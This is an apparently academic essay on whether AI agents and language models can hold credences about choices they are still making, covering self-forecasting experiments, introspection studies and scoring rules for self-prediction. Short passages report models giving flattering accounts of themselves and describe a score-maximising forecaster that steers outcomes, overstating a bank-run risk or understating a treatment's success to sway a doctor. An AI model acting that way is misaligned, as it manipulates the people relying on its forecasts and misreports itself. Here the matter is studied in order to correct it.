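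This result would mean little if all the models behaved alike, since there would be no individual differences to predict. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of the reliable variation in each evaluation was specific to one model. The share was about 4 per cent for the difficulty of exam subjects but about 97 per cent for some tests of whether agents follow company policies. Self-forecasts were weak in both cases. They did contain a little model-specific information that the average of other models' behaviour lacked, mainly in the tests of bias and sycophancy.

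Models did give more flattering answers when asked about themselves. On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description estimated their own rate at 0.15 lower than the rate for AI agents in general. Larger models were not clearly better at describing themselves. On the evaluations that allowed a comparison, the most advanced models' correlations were only 0.02 higher than those of smaller models, though the estimate was uncertain enough that a modest improvement remains possible.

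These findings need not contradict those of Binder or Naphade. Blandfort and Pawar asked about rates across many situations, which no single pass through the network computes. When a model forecasts a property of its answer to one prompt, the network may already be computing that answer. Still, their study suggests a control that the dilemma experiment lacks, which is to ask GPT-5.2 what a capable AI agent in general would conclude after reasoning. If that answer were as close to GPT-5.2's reasoned average as its self-forecast was, the self-forecast could be explained without any knowledge specific to GPT-5.2.

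### Forecasts that change the behaviour they describe

Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of their own behaviour. The models learned to predict the behaviour in the records, but training changed how they behaved, so their forecasts partly described their behaviour before training. Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem. The robot in *FixDT* has the same difficulty, since it can adopt only a belief that remains true once the robot holds it.

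Reading a description it wrote of itself can also affect a model's choices. Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026), in *The Quine Test*, had ten models describe themselves and then make choices on 110 items, such as whether a headline should give a rounded figure or the exact one. They scored the similarity of two sets of choices from 0 to 1. Two fresh copies of the same model scored 0.979 on average, while unrelated models scored about 0.89. When a fresh copy first read the model's self-description, its similarity to the model's original choices fell to 0.918.

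Part of that fall came from adding any text at all to the prompt, since unrelated prose had an effect almost as large. The descriptions also failed to make other models choose more like the model that wrote them. Those other models could follow a text, since they reproduced its choices with a score of about 0.96 when given a list of its actual answers. A model's description of itself can therefore influence its choices without accurately describing what it would have chosen otherwise.

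Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, offers a way to avoid outdated training records. He trained models to report facts about their own processing, and named this ability after the sense by which people know where their limbs are. Some questions are about next-token probabilities, such as what probability the model gave, at a certain word, to the token that came next, or which token it ranked third. Geiping took the correct answer from the network's current processing at each training step, so it was never out of date. After training, the models could answer most types of question to some degree. Where the correct answer had changed during training, they mostly gave the new one.

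This shows that a network can learn to report its own output probabilities, which an ordinary network computes without representing them as facts about itself. However, the questions concern an earlier point in the conversation, where the token has already appeared. Geiping also requires that the reported state exist independently of the report and not change because of it. This requirement makes sense for a sense like proprioception, but a model's forecast of a choice it is still making may well violate it, because stating the forecast could affect the choice.

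### Forecasting by starting to choose

None of these experiments shows that a model has a credence about the act it is currently choosing. Binder and colleagues asked about hypothetical prompts and took the actual outputs from separate conversations. Naphade and colleagues had models make their forecasts before any reasoning, and did not include those forecasts in the runs where the models reasoned. In Levi's terms, such a model is like an agent who predicts their own choice next month or a neighbour's choice. The no-act-credence thesis permits such predictions, so even perfect accuracy would not count against it.

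Self-simulation raises a further difficulty, because a model that forecasts its answer by starting to work it out doesn't need a separate estimate of what it will do. A diner who is asked what she will order may look at the menu, find that she wants the fish, and say so. Her reply is accurate because she has just made the choice, or most of it. The models in Binder and colleagues' study could have predicted single words this way, and Naphade and colleagues' findings about attention are consistent with GPT-5.2 doing something similar with dilemmas.

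Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that introspection in the strong sense requires both privileged access and second-order computation, in which the system represents something about its own states. A model that simulates its output meets only the first condition. They compare this to a model that judges whether a review is positive or negative, which uses its internal states without representing them. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, illustrates the same point with a model that has an artificial urge to say "love". When asked what it is thinking about, the model might begin "I am thinking about" and then say "love" because of the urge, without having recognised any thought beforehand.

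An act credence may not have to meet every condition that Singh and colleagues set for introspection. A person can forecast her choice from her past behaviour, as an onlooker would, and still have a credence about it. But the forecast must be able to differ from her current inclination. If a model's statement that it will choose A only restates its current inclination to choose A, Liu and Price's term "partial intention" describes it better than "credence" does.

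One of Lindsey's experiments suggests that models can sometimes compare what they said with what they had been about to say. He made Claude Opus 4.1 appear to have answered "bread" where the word made no sense, and the model then called it an accident. When he also inserted an internal representation of bread into the model's earlier activity, it accepted the word as its own. The model was apparently checking the word against something like a prior intention. Forecasts made mid-reasoning might draw on the same kind of state, but Lindsey found this ability to compare unreliable and tested it only on words already in the conversation.

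### A test during deliberation

To find out whether a model can have a credence about a choice it is still making, researchers would have to ask it to forecast that choice while it is reasoning. *Reasoning Theater* already contains much of the necessary method. It used probes, forced answers and an outside model that read the unfinished reasoning and predicted the final answer, but it did not ask the reasoning model itself for a forecast.

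A new experiment could add that question. The model would reason about a dilemma and then pick one option. At several points, the researchers would make copies of the run. They would ask one copy how likely it is to end up choosing A, force another to choose immediately, and let a hundred more finish reasoning. The share of those hundred that choose A would approximate the model's chance of choosing A from that point. The original run would continue undisturbed.

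The travel assistant shows why the forced answer matters. Partway through its reasoning, it had a 0.6 chance of eventually recommending the train, but only a 0.2 chance of saying "train" if forced to answer at once. A model that could tell where its reasoning was heading would forecast 0.6. One that forecast by choosing on the spot would tend to say something near 0.2. The expected squared error of a forecast f, when the chance is 0.6, is

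0.6(1 − f)² + 0.4f²

which gives 0.24 for a forecast of 0.6 and 0.40 for a forecast of 0.2. However, a forecaster that always said 0.5 would score 0.25, almost as well as the perfect forecast. Comparing forecasts with the share from the finished copies would therefore be much more informative than scoring each one against a single final choice.

The researchers would also need outside predictors that see the same text. An unrelated model would show how much any reader could infer, and a close relative would deal with Song and colleagues' objection. A copy of the same model, told that the reasoning came from someone else, would show whether it matters that the model takes the choice to be its own. If the model's forecast of its own choice beat all of these predictors and also differed from its forced answer in the right direction, that would be good evidence that the forecast was specific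 to the model's unfinished deliberation. If an outside predictor did just as well, the model might still have an act credence, but one formed as a spectator would form it.

The choice of problems would matter a great deal, because where the model's forced answer does not change during reasoning, a forecast would agree with it and nobody could tell the two apart. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* found that the forced answers of one small model, Qwen3-4B, changed during reasoning on only 32 per cent of questions. On average, the model wrote another 760 tokens after the last change. When it had to select a software tool, its answer hardly ever changed.

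Hard problems create the opposite difficulty, because a model may contain little information about its eventual answer until its reasoning has nearly produced it. In *Reasoning Theater*, DeepSeek-R1's final answers to general knowledge questions were predictable from its internal activity well before the outside reader could predict them. But on graduate-level science questions, all methods started near chance and improved at almost the same rate. The most useful dilemmas would be ones where the forced answer often changes but the later choice is still partly predictable.

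A copy that makes a forecast has stopped reasoning in order to answer, and the run that goes on to choose never sees the forecast. Levi could object that the copy predicts the choice as an observer rather than as the agent making it. In a second version of the experiment, the model would therefore write its forecast into its own reasoning and then continue to its choice. Babu and colleagues found that almost any added text can shift a model's choices, so the researchers could compare the final choices in these runs with those in runs that contained an irrelevant sentence of the same length. They could also replace some forecasts with false ones. If a false forecast of "train" made the assistant more likely to recommend the train, the forecast would be working at least partly as an intention.

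This version could also test whether the model uses its forecast to calculate expected values. Suppose that, halfway through, the assistant may reserve a parking space, which costs its company 1 and saves it 2 if the final recommendation is the car. If the assistant has a 0.4 chance of recommending the car, the expected saving is 0.8, which is less than the cost, so it should not reserve the space. If it instead relied on its forced answer, which favours the car with probability 0.8, it would expect to save 1.6 and would reserve the space. The assistant's instructions would tell it to base the recommendation only on the traveller's interests, so that reserving a space wouldn't make the car more attractive, as betting on an act makes that act more attractive. If the assistant declined the space and then went on weighing train against car as before, it would have used a credence about its own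 act while still deciding on that act.

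## Whether the system that predicts is the system that decides

Defenders of the no-act-credence thesis can accept that a machine contains an accurate forecast of its own act and still deny that the deliberating agent has a credence about that act. A company's files may include a good prediction of its directors' decision that the directors have never read. Likewise, the part of a machine that forecasts may be only an observer of the part that chooses, even though both run on the same hardware. More accurate forecasts would not answer this defence, because its proponents dispute only whether the forecast belongs to the deliberating agent.

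### Answering "what will I do?" by deciding what to do

Liu and Price start from a feature of self-knowledge that philosophers call transparency. Someone who wonders whether she believes that it is raining now answers by considering whether it is raining. If she wonders whether she believed yesterday that it would rain today, she searches her memory instead.

The philosopher Richard Moran explains transparency, a term he takes from Roy Edgley, by distinguishing theoretical inquiry, in which a person gathers evidence about a state of mind and ends up with a description of it, from deliberative inquiry, in which she weighs reasons and forms a belief or an intention. Moran thinks that a person who asks herself what she is going to do normally answers in the second way, by considering what would be good or feasible and then deciding. Her decision gives her ordinary knowledge about a particular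 person, herself, which she can share with others.

Liu and Price illustrate the point with a guest at a bed and breakfast. Each morning the proprietor asks whether he will have toast, and whether he expects to order toast tomorrow. She can treat his answer about today as an order and put it on the bill, but his answer about tomorrow is only a forecast, and it is always wrong. After a week she asks him sarcastically whether he will have toast and whether he expects to order toast today. He might struggle to answer both questions for practical reasons, such as being unable to think about two things before breakfast, or having an expectation that shifts too quickly to be worth reporting. Liu and Price think the deeper reason is transparency, which makes the request for a forecast just a repeat of the request for an order.

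They need this deeper reason because it is not enough that decisions are self-fulfilling. Suppose a coin has "The result is heads" written on one side and "The result is tails" on the other. Whichever sentence lands face up is true, yet someone who knows the coin is biased has evidence about the result before the toss. If deliberation differs from the toss, the difference must lie in how the agent reaches her answer.

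Price argued that a deliberating agent's authority over her act "trumps" any mere prediction of it. Hájek replies that the onlookers are then the ones who should give up their credences, since they lack that authority. This is a fair reply to the word "trumps", but transparency is a claim about method. It explains why a person who is deciding should answer the question of what she will do by making the decision. It doesn't show that her mind holds no evidence-based estimate of what she will do, and Liu and Price don't claim that it does.

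How a machine predicts its own acts depends on its program. A language model that forecasts its output by starting to produce it is transparent in roughly Moran's sense. A robot that predicts its next turn by looking up how often it has gone left in similar rooms is not transparent, and an engineer could build one that runs this search while it compares going left with going right.

### The phone in the owner's pocket

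Liu and Price consider a similar arrangement for a person. A man carries a phone whose digital assistant, Siri, has access to his restaurant bookings, purchases and Facebook "likes". Siri keeps an up-to-date probability for each thing he might do, including the act he is deciding on now. One could describe the man and the phone together as a single system that uses his credences where he has them and Siri's where he has none, and that therefore has a credence about its present act.

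They expect Moran to answer that Siri is not part of the agent because it shares no responsibility for the results of the man's deliberation. On this view, Siri would still be outside the agent even if it sat in the man's skull.

Liu and Price compare this to tennis, where a player can challenge a call and wait for a ruling from Hawk-Eye, a ball-tracking system. A spectator could ask Siri in the meantime. If Hawk-Eye's ruling stands whenever the two disagree, Siri plays no part in the umpiring. If Siri's answer stands instead, Siri has become an umpire and is no longer just predicting the ruling. By contrast, a second screen can show a flight's new arrival time while the flaps on an airport arrivals board are still turning, because the board only passes on information and nobody needs what it shows to be final.

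The comparison yields a practical test for machines, which is to see what happens when the forecast and the choice disagree.

### Authority in a machine with a separate self-model

Self-AIXI keeps its self-model separate from its environment model. Suppose the self-model gives a probability of 0.9 to starting a repair, but the agent's value calculation favours the routine job. The agent does the routine job and then corrects the self-model, so the self-model does not control the choice. In the *FixDT* robot, the motor carries out the robot's predictions, so the forecast determines the act and works as an intention. A defender of the no-act-credence thesis can conclude that a forecast belongs to a mere observer if the choice overrides it, and is itself the choice if it determines the act.

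This argument may exclude too many of the agent's beliefs. Self-AIXI's environment model also doesn't decide what the machine does. It may assign a high probability to the floor being wet, and the machine may cross the floor anyway. If the agent were only the part that selects the action, it would be the step that picks the larger of two numbers, and it would have no beliefs about floors or anything else.

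The defender's best answer is that a forecast's authority depends on what it is about. The machine relies on its environment model's forecast about the floor, but not on its self-model's forecast of the act it is choosing. That difference is real, but it is a difference in how the machine uses the two forecasts, so it doesn't show that the self-model lies outside the agent. Self-AIXI does rely on its self-model's forecasts of its later acts when it estimates the value of its present ones.

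Hájek's remarks about groups support a wider boundary. People say that groups deliberate and have beliefs, and even credences, and Hájek finds the no-act-credence thesis especially implausible for them. Suppose a company's board is debating whether to open a factory, while the company's planning department puts the chance at 80 per cent and starts to recruit staff. It is natural to say that the company expects to open the factory, although the planners have no vote. A machine whose parts were built to serve the same decisions is more like this company than like a man with a phone.

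Responsibility is harder to identify in a machine than authority. Its closest counterpart in a learning system may be the way training assigns credit. When an act turns out badly, training changes the parts that selected it. A separately trained self-model changes only if it predicted the wrong act, regardless of how the act turned out, so by this standard it does not share responsibility for the act.

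Even for people, responsibility may leave room for self-prediction. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) asks whether a person can plan around the fact that she is likely to make certain choices while accepting that they are hers and that she is directly responsible for them. It finds something right in the idea that she cannot, but argues that she can still make some use of self-prediction in deliberation. Vavova similarly thinks that an agent can bet on herself as a bookmaker would, but risks treating something that is up to her as if it were not, and so bringing about her own failure. The robot that kept declining repairs it would have finished made a similar mistake, but a better self-model would have corrected it.

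### One network that both predicts and acts

When a language model writes a forecast and then makes its choice, the same network produces both. It has no separate self-model, so any boundary between the predictor and the decider would have to lie within the network's internal activity. In cases where Esakkiraja and colleagues changed an internal state and the model's choice changed with it, that state had some influence on the choice, whereas a researcher's probe that reads the same state has none.

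Even if one network both forecasts and chooses, the part that forecasts may have no control over the choice. *On decision-prediction fixed points*, a forum post, suggests that an agent which models itself well enough has in effect made its decision. In reply, a commenter compared a person to two agents who share a skull. One writes blog posts about what it wants to do, while the other likes lying in bed and has at least partial control of the body. A network could divide in the same way, particularly if developers trained it on forecasts and choices from different sets of examples. The activity that produces the forecast "I will recommend the train" might then be largely separate from the activity that produces the recommendation.

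Researchers could look for a division between predicting and deciding by altering the internal states that support the model's forecast of its own choice and checking what else changes. If only the forecast changed, the network would contain a part that predicts the choice without influencing what the model does. If the model used the altered forecast to prepare for its choice but still chose on the merits of the options, the forecast would be much closer to an act credence.

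### Whether the boundary makes the thesis true by definition

An opponent can object that this way of drawing the boundary makes the thesis unfalsifiable, because any part of a machine that predicts the act without controlling it falls outside the agent.

Liu and Price largely concede the point. They say that unless there is a good reason to restrict the word "agent", it is trivially true that some agents satisfy the thesis and others don't, so "there is no general thesis to be had". They sympathize with a restriction based on responsibility, but allow that anyone may call the man and his phone an extended agent, and that the thesis fails for agents of that kind. They compare this to a dispute about whether arrivals boards can display information while they update, in which building a board with a second screen would not refute a claim about boards without one.

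The difference between making up one's mind and predicting oneself is important even if it is drawn by definition. But we can learn about machines from the thesis only if we draw the agent's boundary without mentioning prediction. For example, we could define the agent as all the parts whose output affects which option it takes. It would then be an open question whether any of those parts tracks evidence about the coming act. AlphaZero's move probabilities fall inside this boundary because they guide the search whose result they forecast. Levi could still object to how the program uses them, but he could not deny that they belong to the agent.

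### Paying an agent to predict itself

Engineers who want a machine to forecast its own acts might reward it for accuracy. This brings back the problem that Levi and Spohn found with bets on one's own acts. Suppose an agent is choosing between *a*, which brings a reward of 1.0, and *b*, which brings 1.1. Its self-model gives *a* a probability of 0.9. The agent also earns 0.2 times the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the act it takes. The logarithm is zero for a probability of 1 and becomes more negative as the probability falls, so the agent pays a penalty for surprising itself. The two acts are now worth

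*a*: 1.0 + 0.2 × ln 0.9 = 0.98

*b*: 1.1 + 0.2 × ln 0.1 = 0.64

Without the payment, *b* is better by 0.1, but with it, *a* is better by 0.34. So the agent takes *a* only because it expected to, and its forecast comes true.

Training then increases the penalty for taking *b*, because the self-model raises its probability for *a* each time the agent takes *a*.

| Forecast for *a* | Worth of *a* | Worth of *b* | Better act |
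|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.96 | *b* |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.64 | *a* |
| 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.18 | *a* |

The agent's choice switches at a forecast of about 0.62. If its forecast starts above that figure, it settles on the worse act, and if it starts below, it settles on the better one. Its forecasts end up excellent in both cases, so accuracy alone would not show that an agent had settled on the worse act.

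Reducing the payment's weight from 0.2 to 0.04 keeps *b* ahead only if the agent is not too confident that it will choose *a*. If it forecasts *a* with probability 0.9, *b* wins by 1.01 to 1.00, but at 0.99, *b* falls to 0.92 and *a* wins again. The payment would also discourage the agent from randomising when it needs to be unpredictable. At the original weight, an agent that correctly gives each act a probability of one half loses 0.14 per choice on average.

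The agent can avoid the distortion if it chooses its forecast and its act together. The best combination is to forecast *b* with certainty and then do *b*, for a total of 1.1. In Levi's original argument, too, the agent's best option was to do the better act and bet on it at full price. But a forecast chosen this way only reports the decision and gives no information about what the agent was likely to do while it was still comparing the acts.

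### Training the forecast on a separate signal

A simple remedy is to score the self-model separately and leave that score out of the reward that guides the choice. The agent then compares 1.0 with 1.1 and takes *b*. The self-model gave *b* a probability of only 0.1, so it scores poorly, and training raises that probability. After enough choices, the forecast matches what the agent chooses based on those rewards alone. Self-AIXI already works this way, because its rewards come only from the environment.

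The separation between the self-model and the chooser has to extend to the training updates. If they share a network, an update that improves the forecast can also change the choice. Engineers can prevent this by blocking the forecasting updates from the shared parts, but the self-model can then use only information those parts already provide.

The forecast can affect the act even when the separation is complete, because the chooser may read it, or other people may read it and respond. The separate signal does remove the agent's incentive to act as forecast for the sake of the score.

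### Scoring forecasts that influence what they forecast

Researchers have studied the same problem for forecasts about the outside world. Proper scoring rules, such as the logarithmic rule, reward a forecaster for reporting its actual credences, but only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, examined what happens when it does. They call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster believes after making it, so an honest forecast is a fixed point.

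In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. If the forecast is *p*, the true probability of a run becomes

*p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9)

The honest forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecast of 0.1 has an expected score of −0.33. A forecast of 0.97 makes the true probability 0.94 and has an expected score of −0.25, which is close to the best available. An AI that maximised its score would therefore overstate the danger and make a bank run likely, because the outcome is easier to predict when a run is nearly certain than when it is unlikely.

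Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has cases where the only honest forecast does not score best. For yes-or-no questions, they find rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close as one likes to an honest one, provided that a small change in the forecast has a limited effect on the outcome. These rules would be hard to use because they make accuracy matter enormously more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no rule can guarantee that the best-scoring forecast will be that close to an honest one. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10. Chan had already shown in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) that proper rules can reward manipulation, and had proposed a simple class of rules that avoids this in a model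 of yes-or-no forecasts.

An agent's forecast can influence its own act more abruptly than these guarantees allow. In the example with *a* and *b*, the choice stays the same as the forecast for *a* rises from 0.1 to 0.6, then switches completely at 0.62. Oesterheld and colleagues recommend a remedy that doesn't depend on finding a special rule. The trainer lets the forecast have its effect, holds the resulting probabilities fixed, and adjusts the forecast to fit them. Repeating this leads to honest forecasts under suitable conditions, and the forecaster gains nothing by steering the outcome. Training a self-model on a separate signal applies the same idea to an agent's own acts.

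Other researchers ask for forecasts of what would follow each available action. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) defines scoring rules for such forecasts. The forecasts assign no probability to the action itself, so Levi and Spohn could accept them. But if someone uses the forecasts to choose an action and scores only the forecast for that action, the forecaster can still gain by steering the choice. Suppose one treatment works 60 per cent of the time and another 5 per cent. The second treatment's outcome is much easier to predict because it almost always fails, so the forecaster scores better if it understates the first treatment's success rate and the doctor chooses the second.

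*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes removing this incentive by making several forecasters compete. It also describes an earlier solution, in which the decision maker gives every action some chance of being chosen. The decision maker must then occasionally take a bad action, which may be unacceptable when the actions are medical treatments.

### Whether the separate forecast is idle

Once the score no longer affects the reward, the agent can rank *a* and *b* without its forecast. Levi would say that the forecast has become what he calls a useless epiphenomenon. Hájek reports a similar suggestion from Price, that a deliberating agent may have credences about its acts, but they are muted, as if a clutch had disengaged them from the decision. Hájek replies that muted credences are still credences, so the suggestion gives up the original thesis. He also asks what is left of a credence that no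 longer plays its usual role.

For a machine, an engineer can answer that question by listing what the forecast is connected to. A self-model with no effect on the ranking of *a* and *b* may still help the machine prepare for whichever act it takes, as the travel assistant could do when it had to decide early about a parking space. It may also reveal mistakes. If the self-model assigns a probability of 0.99 to *a* but the comparison favours *b*, either the situation is unusual or the comparison has gone wrong, so the machine has a reason to check its figures before it acts. It would be treating the unexpected result as possible evidence of an error, rather than concluding that it should do *a* because it is likely to.

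Levi could answer that preparing is part of the same decision. The assistant's options would then be pairs, such as recommending the train and not reserving a space, and it could choose between them without a forecast. This works for an agent that can compare all the pairs at once. But if the assistant must decide about the space now and needs another hour to compare the train with the car, it has to rely on an estimate of how that comparison will end.

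The forecast could exist even without such uses. Hájek quotes a parallel from Edward Elliott. In Savage's decision theory, the value an agent places on an event outside its control doesn't affect its choice, because the choice can't change the event. People can still prefer one such event to another. Similarly, an agent could have a credence about its own act even if that credence were irrelevant to its choice.

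### Computational limits on self-prediction

A machine may also be unable to predict its decision before it has finished making it. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, argues for this with a method that Alan Turing used. The argument starts with a numbered list of all the programs that answer yes-or-no questions within a certain time, with silence counting as "no". If some general method could predict the answer of every program on the list within the same time, an engineer could use it to write a contrarian program. Given question 57, the contrarian program would predict how program 57 would answer question 57, then give the opposite answer. It would do the same for every other number.

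The contrarian program is fast enough to be on the list, so it has a number of its own. When it receives the question with that number, it has to predict its own answer and then give the opposite, which is impossible. So the general method can't exist. Any method that correctly predicts every program must sometimes take longer than the program it is predicting. Lloyd also gives a version without a time limit, which relies on Turing's proof that no program can work out, for every program, whether that program will ever stop.

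Lloyd concludes that it is "less efficient to simulate yourself than it is simply to be yourself". *Free agency and determinism* (2021) quotes his further claim that a decider can't know her decision beforehand without effectively simulating the whole process. This is true of only some decisions. Suppose a robot adds the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 one at a time and goes left if the total is even. A predictor can multiply 1,000 by 1,001, divide by 2 to get 500,500, and know at once that the robot will go left. Lloyd's proof shows that no shortcut works for every decision, but it doesn't show how many decisions have one.

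A story Lloyd tells about himself illustrates the same point. At a restaurant in Santa Fe, he would study the menu at length, feeling that anything was possible, and then always order the half plate of chile rellenos. His wife knew what he would order without simulating his deliberation, and he could have predicted it from the same record of past orders.

*Does deliberation limit prediction?* describes a different obstacle, which extra computing time would not remove. In its example, a machine predicts people's acts with 99 per cent accuracy as long as they don't see its predictions. Bob, a rebel, doesn't do something if he sees a probability of 50 per cent or more that he will, and does it if he sees a lower one, so whatever the machine shows him will be wrong. The essay concludes that nobody can always predict a free agent, even with full information about the agent and its situation. It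 adds that Bob could be his own predictor, but that he might be unable to rebel if he can't help forming an accurate prediction just before he acts.

These arguments rule out forecasts that are certain, always right and, in some cases, quick, but they don't rule out probabilities. A robot that has gone left in 70 of 100 similar situations can give itself a 0.7 chance of going left before it has compared the options. It will sometimes go right, which is consistent with its forecast. Lloyd accepts that better methods can fail less and less often, though none can succeed every time. His result therefore gives some support to the weak thesis, because an agent often can't be certain of its choice until it has made it. It doesn't support the strong thesis, because an agent that can't yet calculate its decision can still estimate how likely it is to choose each option.

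Bob is harder to accommodate because his sharp threshold means that no probability he sees can match what he then does. If his chance of acting fell steadily from 1 to 0 as the forecast rose from 0 to 1, a forecast of 0.5 would be exactly right. The researchers could also hide the forecast from him, but Liu and Price would then regard it as a bystander's. Most machines don't tend to act against their own forecasts, so a machine could read its forecast while deliberating and use it to prepare without making it much less accurate.
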